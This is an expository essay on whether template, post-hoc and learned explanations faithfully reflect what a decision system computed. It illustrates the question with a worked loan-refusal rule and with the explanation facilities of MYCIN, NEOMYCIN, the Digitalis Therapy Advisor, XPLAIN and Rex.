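# Do Template Explanations Reflect What a Decision System Computed? A Comparison with Post-hoc and Learned Explanations

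## What it means for an explanation to match a decision

Banks use computer programs to decide on loans, hospitals to suggest drug doses, and engineers to steer robots. Many of these programs also produce an explanation of their decision, such as a sentence, a chart or a list of numbers. The explanation may not come from the same computation as the decision. For example, a program can reject a loan application for one reason and print a different one, and the applicant usually can't tell.

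The three main kinds of explanation differ in where their content comes from. A *template explanation* fills slots in prewritten sentences with values from the system's internal state. For example, a programmer writes "refused because ___ is below ___", and the program fills in "income" and "30,000". A *post-hoc explanation* comes from a separate method that runs after the decision. Many such methods feed altered inputs to the system, observe the outputs, and estimate which inputs mattered. A *learned explanation* comes from a model that was trained on example explanations or on general text and produces the words its training makes likely.

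How safe a template explanation is depends on what it means for an explanation to match a decision. Templates seem to leave little room for error because the sentence is fixed and the values come from the system itself.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) defined the two terms that most researchers now use. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.) *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the system's output. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses this definition of faithfulness, but notes that researchers can only measure it through proxies, whose results vary with the task and the model.

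*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) uses two extreme cases to show that faithfulness and plausibility are separate properties. A printout of every numerical weight in a neural network is a perfectly faithful explanation, but it convinces nobody. If someone instead asks readers which features they would use to make the decision, then presents their answers to them as an account of how the model works, they will find it entirely plausible even though it has nothing to do with the model.

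An explanation can help people make better decisions without reflecting how the system reached its own. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented program that highlights random content words in a text when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. The highlights would help people because sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers, but they have no connection with how the program decided. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgements of quality. They add that anyone who could see that an explanation was faithful would already understand the system and would not need the explanation. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, such as one that a judge mistakes for the real basis of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

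The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws a similar distinction. Its *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) lists "explanation accuracy" as a separate principle from "meaningful", which requires that the audience can understand the explanation. An accurate explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output "and/or" the system's process. Explanation accuracy is also separate from decision accuracy, because a system can make a wrong decision and still correctly explain how it reached it. People are a poor benchmark for explanation accuracy. Phillips and colleagues review experiments in which participants gave reasons for choices they had never made. These results should lower expectations of any model that learns to explain by imitating human explanations.

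Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation leaves things out because it is shorter than the process it describes, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a critic can nearly always find an input on which a method fails. They prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular system and range of inputs.

### Where the content comes from

The survey by Lyu and colleagues covers more than 110 methods for explaining language-processing models and sorts them into five families. Its running example is a program that labels the film review "This movie is great. I love it." as positive.

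- *Similarity-based methods* look for training examples that the model represents in much the same way, such as another review that calls a film awesome.
- *Analysis of internal structures* inspects working parts of the model, for instance its attention weights, the numbers by which a network weights some words more heavily than others.
- *Backpropagation-based methods* calculate how strongly the output would respond to a slight change in each word.
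- *Counterfactual intervention* masks "great", or swaps it for "OK", and watches whether the probability of "positive" falls.
- *Self-explanatory models* deliver a justification along with the label.

Lyu and colleagues class self-explanatory models as built-in, because they produce the prediction and explanation together, and the other families as post-hoc. This classification is based on when the explanation is produced, so it does not establish where its content came from. The self-explanatory family includes both models whose architecture exposes the steps they take and models trained to write a sentence of justification. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that a text generator trained on human explanations produces explanations that are mainly plausible, with no guarantee that they are faithful. They also argue that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be verified, and they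 point to attention weights, which researchers had treated as a ready-made explanation until experiments cast doubt on them.

A template fixes the form of an explanation, but a programmer can fill it with content from any source, so templates are not a separate family in this scheme.

### Four steps from decision to reader

Four steps lie between a decision and a reader's understanding of it. The system records something about what it did, a programmer or a method selects part of that record, a sentence expresses that part, and the reader infers something from the sentence. Errors can enter at each step, and fixed wording can prevent them only in the third.

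Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model that turns a faithful analysis into prose can over-interpret it, omit parts of it or invent causes. A template cannot do this, because its wording stays the same from one decision to the next.

*Position* (Dodge and Burnett, 2020) describes a template explanation that gave evidence against the decision it accompanied. A program predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, and a fixed sentence below the prediction gave the number of people in the training data who matched the defendant and the percentage of them who had reoffended. In one instance, the prediction was "likely to reoffend", but the sentence reported that 2 of the 8 matching people (25%) had reoffended. The wording had worked as designed, but the program did not decide by comparing the defendant with similar people. A separate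 calculation supplied the figures, so the content was post-hoc although the form was a template.

Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from an explanation that counts as faithful. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2021), Jacovi and Goldberg study systems with two parts, a selector that highlights some words in a text and a predictor that decides from the highlighted words alone. The highlights are faithful by the usual standard, since the predictor provably received nothing else. But the selector could make the decision itself and encode it in the positions of the highlights, regardless of the words. The natural conclusion, that the program weighed those words, would then be wrong. To test whether the positions carry information about the decision, the researchers trained another model to guess the decision from them alone. For one system, on a news-sorting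 task where chance gives 25%, it was right about 35% of the time. As they acknowledge, this does not prove that the predictor used the signal, but nothing in the design prevented it. They call it *social attribution* when people credit a program with the intentions a person would have had in producing the same explanation.

### A refused loan, worked in full

A very small program is enough to show the recording and inference steps failing together. It approves a loan if the applicant's income is at least 30,000 and, in addition, either the debt ratio is at most 0.4 or there is a guarantor. Write I for a sufficient income, D for an acceptable debt ratio and G for a guarantor, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or". The rule is then

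approve if I ∧ (D ∨ G).

The program checks income first and stops if the income is too low. Otherwise it checks the debt ratio, and it looks for a guarantor only if the debt ratio is too high.

An applicant has an income of 25,000, a debt ratio of 0.5 and no guarantor. The *trace*, the record of the steps the program executed, has a single entry: income 25,000, required 30,000, failed. The template produces "refused because income is below 30,000". This accurately describes the execution, since the program made that comparison, the comparison failed, and the program stopped. The applicant later reapplies with an income of 35,000. This time the applicant passes the income check, but the program refuses the application again because the debt ratio is too high and there is no guarantor.

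| Income | Debt ratio | Guarantor | Checks executed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 0.5 | no | income | refused |
| 35,000 | 0.5 | no | income, debt ratio, guarantor | refused |
| 35,000 | 0.3 | no | income, debt ratio | approved |
| 35,000 | 0.5 | yes | income, debt ratio, guarantor | approved |
| 25,000 | 0.3 | no | income | refused |

The template reported what the program executed, but not what would have changed the outcome. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) addresses the latter by defining a *sufficient reason* as a set of facts about the case that guarantees the decision whatever the remaining facts are, and from which no fact can be removed without losing that guarantee. With ¬ for "not", the program refuses whenever ¬I ∨ (¬D ∧ ¬G) holds. Our applicant's refusal therefore has two sufficient reasons: the low income by itself, and the high debt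 ratio together with the missing guarantor. Darwiche and Hirth allow the word "because" only where a decision has exactly one sufficient reason, so by their test the template should not have used it. They would accept "The refusal would stand even if the income were high enough, because the debt ratio is above 0.4 and there is no guarantor."

The same condition, ¬I ∨ (¬D ∧ ¬G), can be rearranged as (¬I ∨ ¬D) ∧ (¬I ∨ ¬G) to show what the applicant would have to change. Each bracket lists facts that the applicant could change together to reverse the refusal: income and debt ratio, or income and guarantor. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, call these sets *necessary reasons* and show that they coincide with what other researchers call contrastive explanations. Their example is a college applicant rejected with a low test score, a medium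 grade average, a failed essay and a failed interview. That rejection also has two sufficient reasons, but both include the failed interview, so passing the interview would be enough to reverse it. The loan applicant's two sufficient reasons have no fact in common, so no single change would reverse the refusal.

The applicant in the last row of the table has the same income but a debt ratio of 0.3. Low income is the only sufficient reason in this case, so "because" is correct, and 5,000 more in income would bring approval. Both applicants receive the same sentence because the program stopped at the same check with the same numbers. Neither better wording nor a more careful selection from the trace could distinguish the two cases, since the program never checked the debt ratio and the trace does not contain it. To tell each applicant what would help, a programmer has to go back to the rule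 and compute something that the decision did not require.

The order of the checks also affects the explanation. Suppose a programmer rewrites the program to check debt ratio and guarantor before income. It makes the same decision for every possible applicant, but our first applicant now reads "refused because the debt ratio is above 0.4 and there is no guarantor". Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rest on the assumption that two systems share a reasoning process if their outputs always agree, so a method that explains them differently must be unfaithful. Lyu and colleagues reject this assumption, noting that different sorting algorithms all return the same sorted list, yet nobody expects one explanation to fit them all. Their view is better for an explanation that reports what the program executed, but it means the applicant gets a different account of the same refusal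 depending on a programmer's choice that could never have affected the result.

Traces can also include checks that the decision did not depend on. When the applicant returns with 35,000, the trace has three entries, and a template that prints them all will mention that the income was sufficient, even though the application would have been refused at any income. Decision trees, which many people regard as the model of an interpretable system, are branching sequences of checks much like the loan program, and they have the same problem. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) proves that the path a tree follows can be arbitrarily longer than the reason for its answer. In one published tree, built by a tool designed to find small and readable trees, a path checked five features where two were enough. The paper gives fast algorithms for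 removing the surplus, but they require a further computation on the rule, in addition to reading out the trace.

### Nothing false, nothing missing

Two terms from formal logic help to identify an explanation's faults. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, define *soundness* as the extent to which each part of an explanation is true of the underlying system ("nothing but the truth"), and *completeness* as the extent to which the explanation describes all of that system ("the whole truth"). An explanation is less sound if it uses a simpler model to explain a complicated one, and less complete if it mentions only some of the factors.

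The loan sentence is sound and complete with respect to the execution, because the program ran one check and the sentence reports it. It is incomplete with respect to the rule. An applicant who takes "because" to mean that a higher income would have secured the loan now believes something false, even though the program reported its own steps accurately. NIST's "and/or" obscures this difference, since the sentence reflects the system's process but gives only one of two reasons for the output.

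Fixing one fault can cause the other. Dodge and Burnett consider rewording their reoffending template so that it can no longer contradict the prediction. The original reported that 20 of 80 matching people had reoffended, and the new version would mention only the 20. The new sentence is still true, but it always supports the decision because it omits the 60 people who count against that decision. Dodge and Burnett present this as a deliberately bad design and add that the field has no way to measure how much worse it is.

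Kulesza and colleagues tested how soundness and completeness affect people's understanding of explanations. Seventeen participants with no background in computing listened to songs recommended by a program and received one of four versions of a paper explanation. The soundest versions described the program's actual mechanism for choosing songs, a vote among 100 decision trees, while the least sound replaced it with a single check on one feature. The researchers scored each participant's understanding by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones. The group with the soundest and most complete version took three of the four highest scores, and only its members described the song selection correctly. Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness helped more than soundness, and that people lost trust in explanations whose soundness was very low. With about four people per group, the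 results are suggestive at best, but they count against the common assumption that a one-line reason is best for a layperson.

### How researchers test for a match

There are four main types of faithfulness test, each with assumptions that can fail. Deletion tests remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and look for a large change in the output. Counterfactual tests change an input and compare the new decision with what the explanation implied, as in the move from 25,000 to 35,000. Prediction tests give the explanation to an observer, human or machine, and measure how much better the observer predicts the system's decisions on other inputs. Planted-reason tests build a system whose basis for decisions is known in advance, for example by rewriting film reviews so that only the choice between "the" and "a" reveals the label, and check whether the explanation identifies that basis.

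Choosing a test of faithfulness means choosing a definition of it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) bases its definition on prediction, so a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the system will do on related inputs. By that standard, the loan sentence does well for an applicant with 20,000, whom the observer rightly expects the program to refuse, and badly for one with 35,000 and the same debts. A test that compared the sentence with the trace would pass it in both cases. Because the loan rule is fully known, it can also serve as a small test case for methods that don't use a trace, such as those that measure each input's share in the refusal with a number called a Shapley value.

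## Two medical advisers of the 1970s and 1980s: MYCIN and the Digitalis Therapy Advisor

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics. Unlike a loan rule with three checks, it was too large to take in at a glance. Its rules were numbered into the five hundreds, and it could ask a doctor more than thirty questions in one consultation. Its builders explained it by translating its rules, and its record of using them, into English. Programmers use much the same method when they fill templates from a modern robot's record of goals and actions.

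### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

A doctor typed in facts about the patient and about the organisms a laboratory had grown from samples. MYCIN combined these facts with if-then rules that its builders had collected from specialists. Under Rule 009, for example, if an organism is Gram-negative and round (a "coccus"), there is strong evidence that it is *Neisseria*. "Gram-negative" is a result on the Gram stain, a dye test that divides most bacteria into two groups.

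MYCIN stored this rule in the programming language LISP. Its first condition is (SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG) and its conclusion is (CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800). CNTXT stands for whichever organism MYCIN is considering. GRAM and IDENTITY are *parameters*, properties that can take different values. The number 800 encodes a *certainty factor* of 0.8, which is how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold. TALLY carries the certainty of the conditions over to the conclusion.

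MYCIN worked backwards from a goal to the facts needed to reach it, a method called *backward chaining*. To identify an organism, it collected the rules with conclusions about identity and tried them one after another. If a condition depended on a parameter with no value yet, finding that value became a new goal, and MYCIN tried the rules for that parameter or asked the doctor.

As it ran, MYCIN built a *history tree*, which Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Each node is a goal and lists the question MYCIN asked, the rules it tried and, for each rule, whether it succeeded or why it failed. If a rule led to a new goal, that goal goes beneath the rule. In the published example, the top goal is the identity of ORGANISM-1. Rule 003 required the organism's category, so "category" is below Rule 003. Rule 037, which can settle the category, depended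 on whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, so that goal is one level lower. The history tree is a trace in the sense used for the loan program, with the links between goals preserved.

### From a rule to a sentence

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, recounts that Edward Shortliffe added a RULE command that displayed, in LISP, the rule behind the system's current question. (It dates the first published examples to 1973.) At their weekly meetings, the researchers realised that an English version would give a doctor part of the reason for the question, so they attached a short English phrase to every parameter, every predicate such as SAME, and the other main components of the rules.

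MYCIN then translated the rule by filling in blanks. The phrase for SAME had blanks for a parameter, an object and a value. With GRAM and GRAMNEG filled in, it became "The gram stain of the organism is gramneg". The phrase for CONCLUDE turned the 800 into "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)". According to Scott and colleagues, the rule language had only 60 such building blocks, so a specialist could add a new rule without anyone having to write a sentence for it. MYCIN used the same stored rule to reason and to explain, so editing the rule changed both the reasoning and the explanation.

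Randall Davis extended this in his thesis program, TEIRESIAS. He renamed the RULE command WHY and added the history tree so that a doctor could follow the chain of goals upwards by asking WHY repeatedly. He also added a HOW command for going down other branches.

In the exchange that Scott and colleagues print, MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN prints its interpretation of the query (why it is important to determine this), then answers that the information will help to find the category of ORGANISM-1. Under the words "It has already been established that", it lists three conditions of Rule 037: the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and "facultative", meaning able to grow with or without oxygen. It then prints the remaining condition, that the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. If this holds, there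 is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the *Enterobacteriaceae*, a family of gut bacteria. A second WHY moves up one level of the tree, to Rule 003 and the goal of identifying the organism.

The doctor then asks HOW about the condition that the organism is facultative. MYCIN prints that Rule 027 gave 0.8 for "facultative" and 0.2 for "anaerobic" (unable to grow with oxygen present), so it treated the organism as facultative. When the doctor asks HOW about the Gram stain, MYCIN prints "You said so [question 11]."

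The answer to WHY had put both facts under the same heading, although one was the doctor's own report and the other was an inference with a competing conclusion. The doctor could learn this only by asking HOW. The WHY answer did not misreport the program, but a doctor who asked nothing further could easily have mistaken the inference for a laboratory result.

After a consultation, doctors could also type questions in ordinary English. MYCIN had several answer templates for each type of question, and a routine used the history tree to choose among them. A question about how MYCIN knew something might get the template beginning "I used <rule> to conclude that" or the one beginning "In answer to question", depending on where the value had come from. MYCIN could also explain why it had *not* concluded something. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it searched for rules that could have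 reached that conclusion, found Rule 033, and reported that the rule required a round organism while ORGANISM-1 was a rod. The loan template could not have done this because it drew only on the checks the program had executed, whereas MYCIN's routines could compare the trace with the whole set of rules.

### Phrases that did not fit what they described

MYCIN generated its explanations from its rules, but people had written the phrases it used, and a phrase could describe something poorly. William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN as a doctoral student, gives two examples in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*.

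The first example is MYCIN's certainty factors. Clancey reports that in rules about causes of disease, these numbers generally mixed probability with a judgement of costs and benefits. Specialists gave a higher number to a diagnosis that would be dangerous to overlook when choosing treatment. MYCIN nevertheless printed the number as a strength of evidence, so a doctor reading "strongly suggestive evidence" for a factor of 0.8 could not tell how much of the number reflected caution.

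The meaning of a parameter could also change over time. Rule authors used "significance" both for evidence of infection and for cultures free of contamination. As long as each new rule adjusted the parameter in a useful direction, MYCIN's advice stayed good and nobody had to notice the double meaning. Every explanation containing the word matched the stored rule exactly but was still vague.

Another weakness of MYCIN's account of its control process, meaning how it chose and ran rules, was that it could become outdated. Scott and colleagues state that the explanation routines read the rules but did not read the code of the interpreter, the part of MYCIN that ran them. Programmers instead built their own understanding of the interpreter into each routine. If someone had changed how the interpreter selected rules without updating the routines, MYCIN would have kept describing the old behaviour.

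### What the order of the rules concealed

Clancey found larger gaps when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. His tutoring program, GUIDON, was supposed to reuse MYCIN's explanation facility, and he was surprised by how little it could help students. MYCIN could connect a question to a rule and a rule to a goal, but it could not explain why it pursued one goal before another or why anyone should believe the rule.

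Two of its rules about bacterial meningitis show the problem. Rule 535 applies to alcoholics and Rule 543 to patients taking steroids. MYCIN tried rules in numerical order, so it asked about alcohol before steroids. The numbers depended on when each rule was entered, and in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1981) calls the order "fixed, but completely arbitrary". A doctor who typed WHY when asked about alcohol would get an accurate translation of Rule 535, which contains nothing about steroids or about order.

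The order of conditions within a rule was often deliberate. MYCIN's top rule, Rule 092, has three conditions: gather information about the cultures, determine whether the organisms in them need treatment, and consider circumstantial evidence for other organisms. These are the steps of a procedure, but the English translation joins them with "and", as if they could stand in any order. Clancey worked out the overall strategy by writing down the order in which MYCIN settled its goals. It first established whether there was an infection, then what kind, and later whether a case of meningitis was bacterial and which bacteria to treat. This strategy moves sensibly from general to specific, and a student would benefit from learning it, but no translation of a rule could express it because no single rule contains it.

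Some rule conditions serve only to prevent unnecessary questions. Rule 535 requires the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition, which Clancey calls a *screening clause*, keeps the system from asking the doctor whether a child is an alcoholic, on the assumption that children are not. The translated rule lists this condition alongside alcoholism, so being an adult looks like further evidence for the same bacteria.

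Order could also affect the conclusion. Rule 086 suggests values for an organism's oxygen requirements if these are "not known" and the laboratory took the culture more than two days ago. MYCIN tried this rule only after all the ordinary rules about oxygen requirements had failed to determine them. The condition "not known" therefore makes the rule a fallback, but the rule's English version looks like that of any other rule. Clancey restates the underlying principle as saying that if nothing has been observed, one should consider situations with no visible signs, such as an organism that grows slowly.

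### The tetracycline rule

Clancey's best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight years old. MYCIN could apply the rule and translate it into English, but had no record of why it existed. The reason is that tetracycline binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, and doctors avoid drugs that cause undesirable changes to the body.

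The missing reason matters when the rule should be broken. If tetracycline would treat a child's potentially fatal infection, stained teeth are the lesser harm. Knowing the reason for the rule lets a doctor weigh the two harms. From the age limit alone, the doctor might think the drug is deadly to young children.

MYCIN's explanation was still faithful to this step, because the program compared an age with eight and did not use the chemistry of bones and teeth. In Kulesza and colleagues' terms, the explanation was sound and gave a complete account of the step, but it left out why specialists had written the step. Clancey adds that specialists often do not go through such reasons either. When he and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they followed, the physicians very often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively.

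A justification also has no natural stopping point. One could explain the tetracycline rule by the stained teeth, by the drug's binding to bone, or by the theory of chemical bonds. And a justification can be useful without being true. The idea of "bacteria eating glucose" helped medical students remember the correct rule connecting low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis, though biologists have since discredited that idea.

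Clancey wrote a program that supplied some of the missing reasons for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to a general script for infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies there and causes symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, it explained that alcoholics have lower resistance to infection and can inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, which lets organisms reach the lungs. This gives a student a reason to accept the rule but no further information about how MYCIN reached a diagnosis, because MYCIN never ran the script.

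### Putting the strategy into the program: NEOMYCIN

Clancey rebuilt MYCIN's decision program as NEOMYCIN so that it could explain its strategy. NEOMYCIN separates medical knowledge from *meta-rules*, general rules about what to do next. Davis had already given MYCIN some meta-rules, but they were about particular diseases. One was that, for a pelvic abscess, MYCIN should try rules mentioning *Enterobacteriaceae* before those mentioning Gram-positive rods. This order followed the principle of considering common causes first, but the meta-rule did not state that principle, just as ordinary rules did not state their medical reasons.

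NEOMYCIN's meta-rules state such principles directly. One is that if a hypothesis has unusual causes, the program should pursue them. When the current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, NEOMYCIN looks up the label "unusual causes" in its classification of diseases, finds Gram-negative rods and two other groups of bacteria, adds them to its list and pursues each in turn. A low white blood cell count would be relevant to Gram-negative rods, but NEOMYCIN first asks more broadly whether anything has weakened the patient's defences, as a physician would.

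NEOMYCIN made explicit the strategy, the hierarchy of diseases and the relations between findings, such as "is a subtype of" or "causes". *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* mentions a later explanation facility for NEOMYCIN that used this knowledge to answer WHY and HOW questions. These explanations can be faithful about strategy because the program consults the meta-rules when choosing its next step. Writing a description of MYCIN's strategy and storing it beside the old rules would have been easier, but nothing would have guaranteed that the description matched the program's behavior. Clancey reports that the rebuilding required many hours with the original authors to work out what their rules and conditions were for.

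### Translated code and canned text

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology met similar problems with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that advised on a single drug. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but an effective dose is close to a toxic one, and patients vary widely. The program lowered its recommended dose for patients with conditions that make the drug more dangerous, such as too much calcium or too little potassium in the blood.

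In 1979, William Swartout had medical students and fellows run the Digitalis Therapy Advisor and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. Some questions were about method, such as how the program had calculated a target. Others asked for justification, such as why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The reason was upcoming surgery, which can make patients more sensitive to digitalis. The program could answer questions about method but not requests for justification.

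Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, distinguishes two ways to produce a program's explanations. In the first, called *canned text*, a programmer writes English sentences in advance and attaches them to parts of the program. The simplest examples are error messages, such as a notice that the patient is too young for the program to treat. In the second, an explanation routine translates the program's code, or the trace of its execution, into English. The Digitalis Therapy Advisor used the second method.

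Canned text is simple to produce, but it can become wrong if a programmer changes the code without updating the text. In Swartout's examples, the original advisor multiplied the dose by 0.75 if blood calcium was above 10, while a later version used a threshold of 11 and a multiplier of 0.8. Suppose the original had included the canned sentence "The dose is reduced by a quarter because calcium is above 10" and nobody had updated it. For a patient with a calcium level of 13, the sentence would say a quarter when the new program had reduced the dose by a fifth. For a patient at 10.5, it would describe a reduction that the new program would not make. An explanation translated from the code would contain the new numbers as soon as the program did. Lenders' stored reason phrases carry the same risk as canned text.

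In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout gives two more objections to canned text. Programmers have to anticipate every question, which is nearly impossible for a large system. The computer also has no representation of what a stored sentence means, so it can't use one to draw an analogy or give a less detailed version.

Translation has its own faults, which come from following the code too closely. Asked how it had checked a patient for myxedema, a condition caused by an underactive thyroid, the old advisor listed four steps:

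- It added myxedema to the "present and correctable conditions".
- It removed myxedema from the "degradable conditions".
- It set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67.
- It added myxedema to the "reasons of reduction".

Three of these are bookkeeping. The one that matters to a doctor, a one-third cut in the dose, appears only as a factor, so a physician could easily miss the point of the list even though nothing in it is false. Swartout also notes that the translation uses the programmer's names for variables and procedures, so doctors can understand it only if those names mean something to them. The explanation is therefore guaranteed to match the code's operations and numbers, but there is no guarantee that "degradable conditions" is a good name for what the list contains.

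### XPLAIN: keeping a record of how the program was written

A programmer writes code to reduce the digitalis dose when calcium is high because of facts about the heart. The finished code runs without those facts, just as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder does. Swartout, who uses this comparison, concluded that the justification had to come from the process of writing the program. His system XPLAIN therefore wrote the program itself and recorded how it did so.

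XPLAIN starts from two bodies of knowledge. The *domain model* contains facts about causes. For example, high calcium increases the heart's "automaticity", the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker, and this can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. Low potassium and high doses of digitalis have the same effect. The *domain principles* are general methods for getting things done. One of them has three parts:

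1. The goal is to anticipate a drug's toxicity.
2. The rationale is a pattern to look for in the domain model, in which some finding causes a dangerous change that the drug also causes.
3. The method is to reduce the dose if the finding is present and otherwise to maintain it.

XPLAIN's program writer begins with the goal "Administer Digitalis" and breaks it down into smaller goals. When it reaches "Anticipate Toxicity", it selects this principle and searches the domain model for the pattern. High calcium and low potassium both fit. The program writer makes a copy of the method for each, filling in "high calcium" or "low potassium" for the finding and "digitalis" for the drug. It then breaks these copies down until only basic operations remain, such as multiplying two numbers. The resulting tree of goals, which Swartout calls the *refinement structure*, has the finished program at its lowest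 level and the steps of its derivation above.

The writer must also decide what the program should do for a patient with both conditions. Reducing the dose twice makes sense only if neither condition causes the other and having both is worse than having one. XPLAIN checks these requirements against the domain model. It also requires each reduction to be a multiplication, since repeated subtraction could produce a negative dose.

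When the finished program prompts the doctor for the patient's potassium level and the doctor types "why?", the explanation routine finds the current step in the refinement structure. It states the goal above that step, translates the rationale with the matching facts filled in, and then translates the step itself. The resulting explanation is that the program is anticipating digitalis toxicity, that low potassium and digitalis both increase automaticity, which can lead to fibrillation, and that the program will therefore reduce the dose if potassium is low. If the next question is about calcium, the explanation is shorter and notes the parallel with potassium. The routine still uses templates, and Swartout attributes the improvement more to the recorded derivation than to skill in generating English.

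XPLAIN also let a programmer mark parts of a method as being of interest only to computer specialists, and it left those parts out when addressing a doctor. This removes the bookkeeping that cluttered the old explanations, but it relies on the programmer to judge what doctors need. Swartout regretted that XPLAIN could not explain the checks on combining reductions, even though it is a medical question whether two conditions add to each other's danger.

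Those checks uncovered an error in the original advisor, which had treated myxedema as a condition that increases sensitivity to digitalis, like high calcium. While preparing the domain model, Swartout found that myxedema did not add to the other conditions as the principle required. The medical literature showed that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. The program should therefore have used myxedema to adjust its estimate of excretion instead of treating it as another sensitivity. The old advisor had translated this mistaken step faithfully, so a doctor could have spotted the mistake from the translation, but only with enough knowledge of pharmacology to object to the classification.

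XPLAIN's justifications describe how it derived the advisory program, not what the program computes during a patient's consultation. When advising on a patient, the program compares a calcium level with 11 and, if the level is higher, multiplies the dose by 0.8. It does no reasoning about fibrillation, because XPLAIN did that reasoning earlier, when it wrote the code. The justification accurately explains why the code exists, provided the code has not changed since XPLAIN wrote it. If a programmer edited the finished program by hand, the justification could stop matching it, much as canned text can. Programmers can avoid this by changing the domain model or the principles and having XPLAIN write the program again. XPLAIN did allow programmers to write some parts by hand, and it could translate these parts, but it had no derivation from which to justify them.

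### Rex: an explanation with its own line of reasoning

MYCIN, NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN all draw on a record of something a program did. Michael Wick and William Thompson deliberately dropped that restriction. Their system, Rex, takes the conclusion and some elements of the decision program's reasoning, then solves the separate problem of constructing a good explanation for that conclusion.

In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) argue that existing explanations suited the engineers who maintain a system far better than the people who use it, because they were little more than a trace of detailed steps. The myxedema printout is a good example of such a trace. Wick and Thompson (1989) argue that an effective explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add further knowledge of the subject.

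Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguishes the *line of reasoning* that the system followed from the *line of explanation* that the second process constructs. He defends this separation by comparing it to how human experts explain their work. They remember only parts of how they solved a problem and fill in the rest from sources such as textbooks, and he suggests that this freedom to reconstruct may be part of what makes their explanations so good. Engineers would also not have to choose a method that users can follow, because the explanation could substitute a simpler strategy that reaches the same solution if the system's own was too complicated for a particular user.

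The old printouts show that Wick and Thompson were right about the audience. The difficulty is what users will do with a substituted method, and Swartout's work on digitalis offers a test case. An early version of the advisor cut the dose by a fixed percentage if potassium was below a threshold, while a later one cut it more the further potassium fell. Swartout thought that a future system might present the older, simpler method first, as a "white lie" of the kind that teachers tell, and then correct it. A reconstructed explanation could present that method and never correct it.

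In an invented example, the starting dose is 0.25 mg and the potassium threshold is 3.5. The program cuts the dose by 4% for every 0.1 that potassium is below the threshold. The explanation is "Potassium is below 3.5, so the dose is cut by 20%."

| Potassium | Dose the program recommends | Dose the explanation implies |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 0.24 mg | 0.20 mg |
| 3.0 | 0.20 mg | 0.20 mg |
| 2.5 | 0.15 mg | 0.20 mg |

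For a patient with a potassium level of 3.0, the explanation gives the right dose, and a doctor who checks the arithmetic will find no mistake. But the doctor will also expect the same dose for a patient at 2.5, who gets a quarter less. The explanation therefore fails a counterfactual test that changes the potassium level.

The potassium case counts against one conclusion of a 1993 workshop that Wick summarises. Participants thought that, for some users, reconstruction could answer comparative questions, such as what would happen if a value were different, without consulting the system's own method. In the potassium case, the reconstruction fails on a comparative question. An explanation routine could avoid this failure by running the real program on the altered input, but it would then be consulting the system's method.

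A good reconstruction can also hide a fault. If the old advisor recommended a smaller dose for a patient with myxedema, Rex might use a medical textbook to explain that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis, so the patient needs less. This explanation is medically correct and supports the recommendation, but it hides the fact that the program had put myxedema in the wrong category and would combine it wrongly with other conditions. The clumsy translation at least gave the doctor a chance to notice the error.

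Wick sees an opportunity in such disagreements. If a system has learned some of its rules from experience, trying to justify them independently may reveal exceptions that the learning process missed. XPLAIN exposed the myxedema error in a similar way. But this benefit depends on someone comparing the reconstruction with the original reasoning, which a user who receives only the reconstruction cannot do.

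The comparison with human experts is weaker support than it appears, because people also give fluent reasons for choices they never made, as in the experiments that Phillips and colleagues review. Wick describes the task as finding "plausible connections" between elements of the system's reasoning, and more than one set of connections may fit. Swartout had considered working backwards from a finished program to the principles behind it, but rejected the idea partly because the result could be ambiguous.

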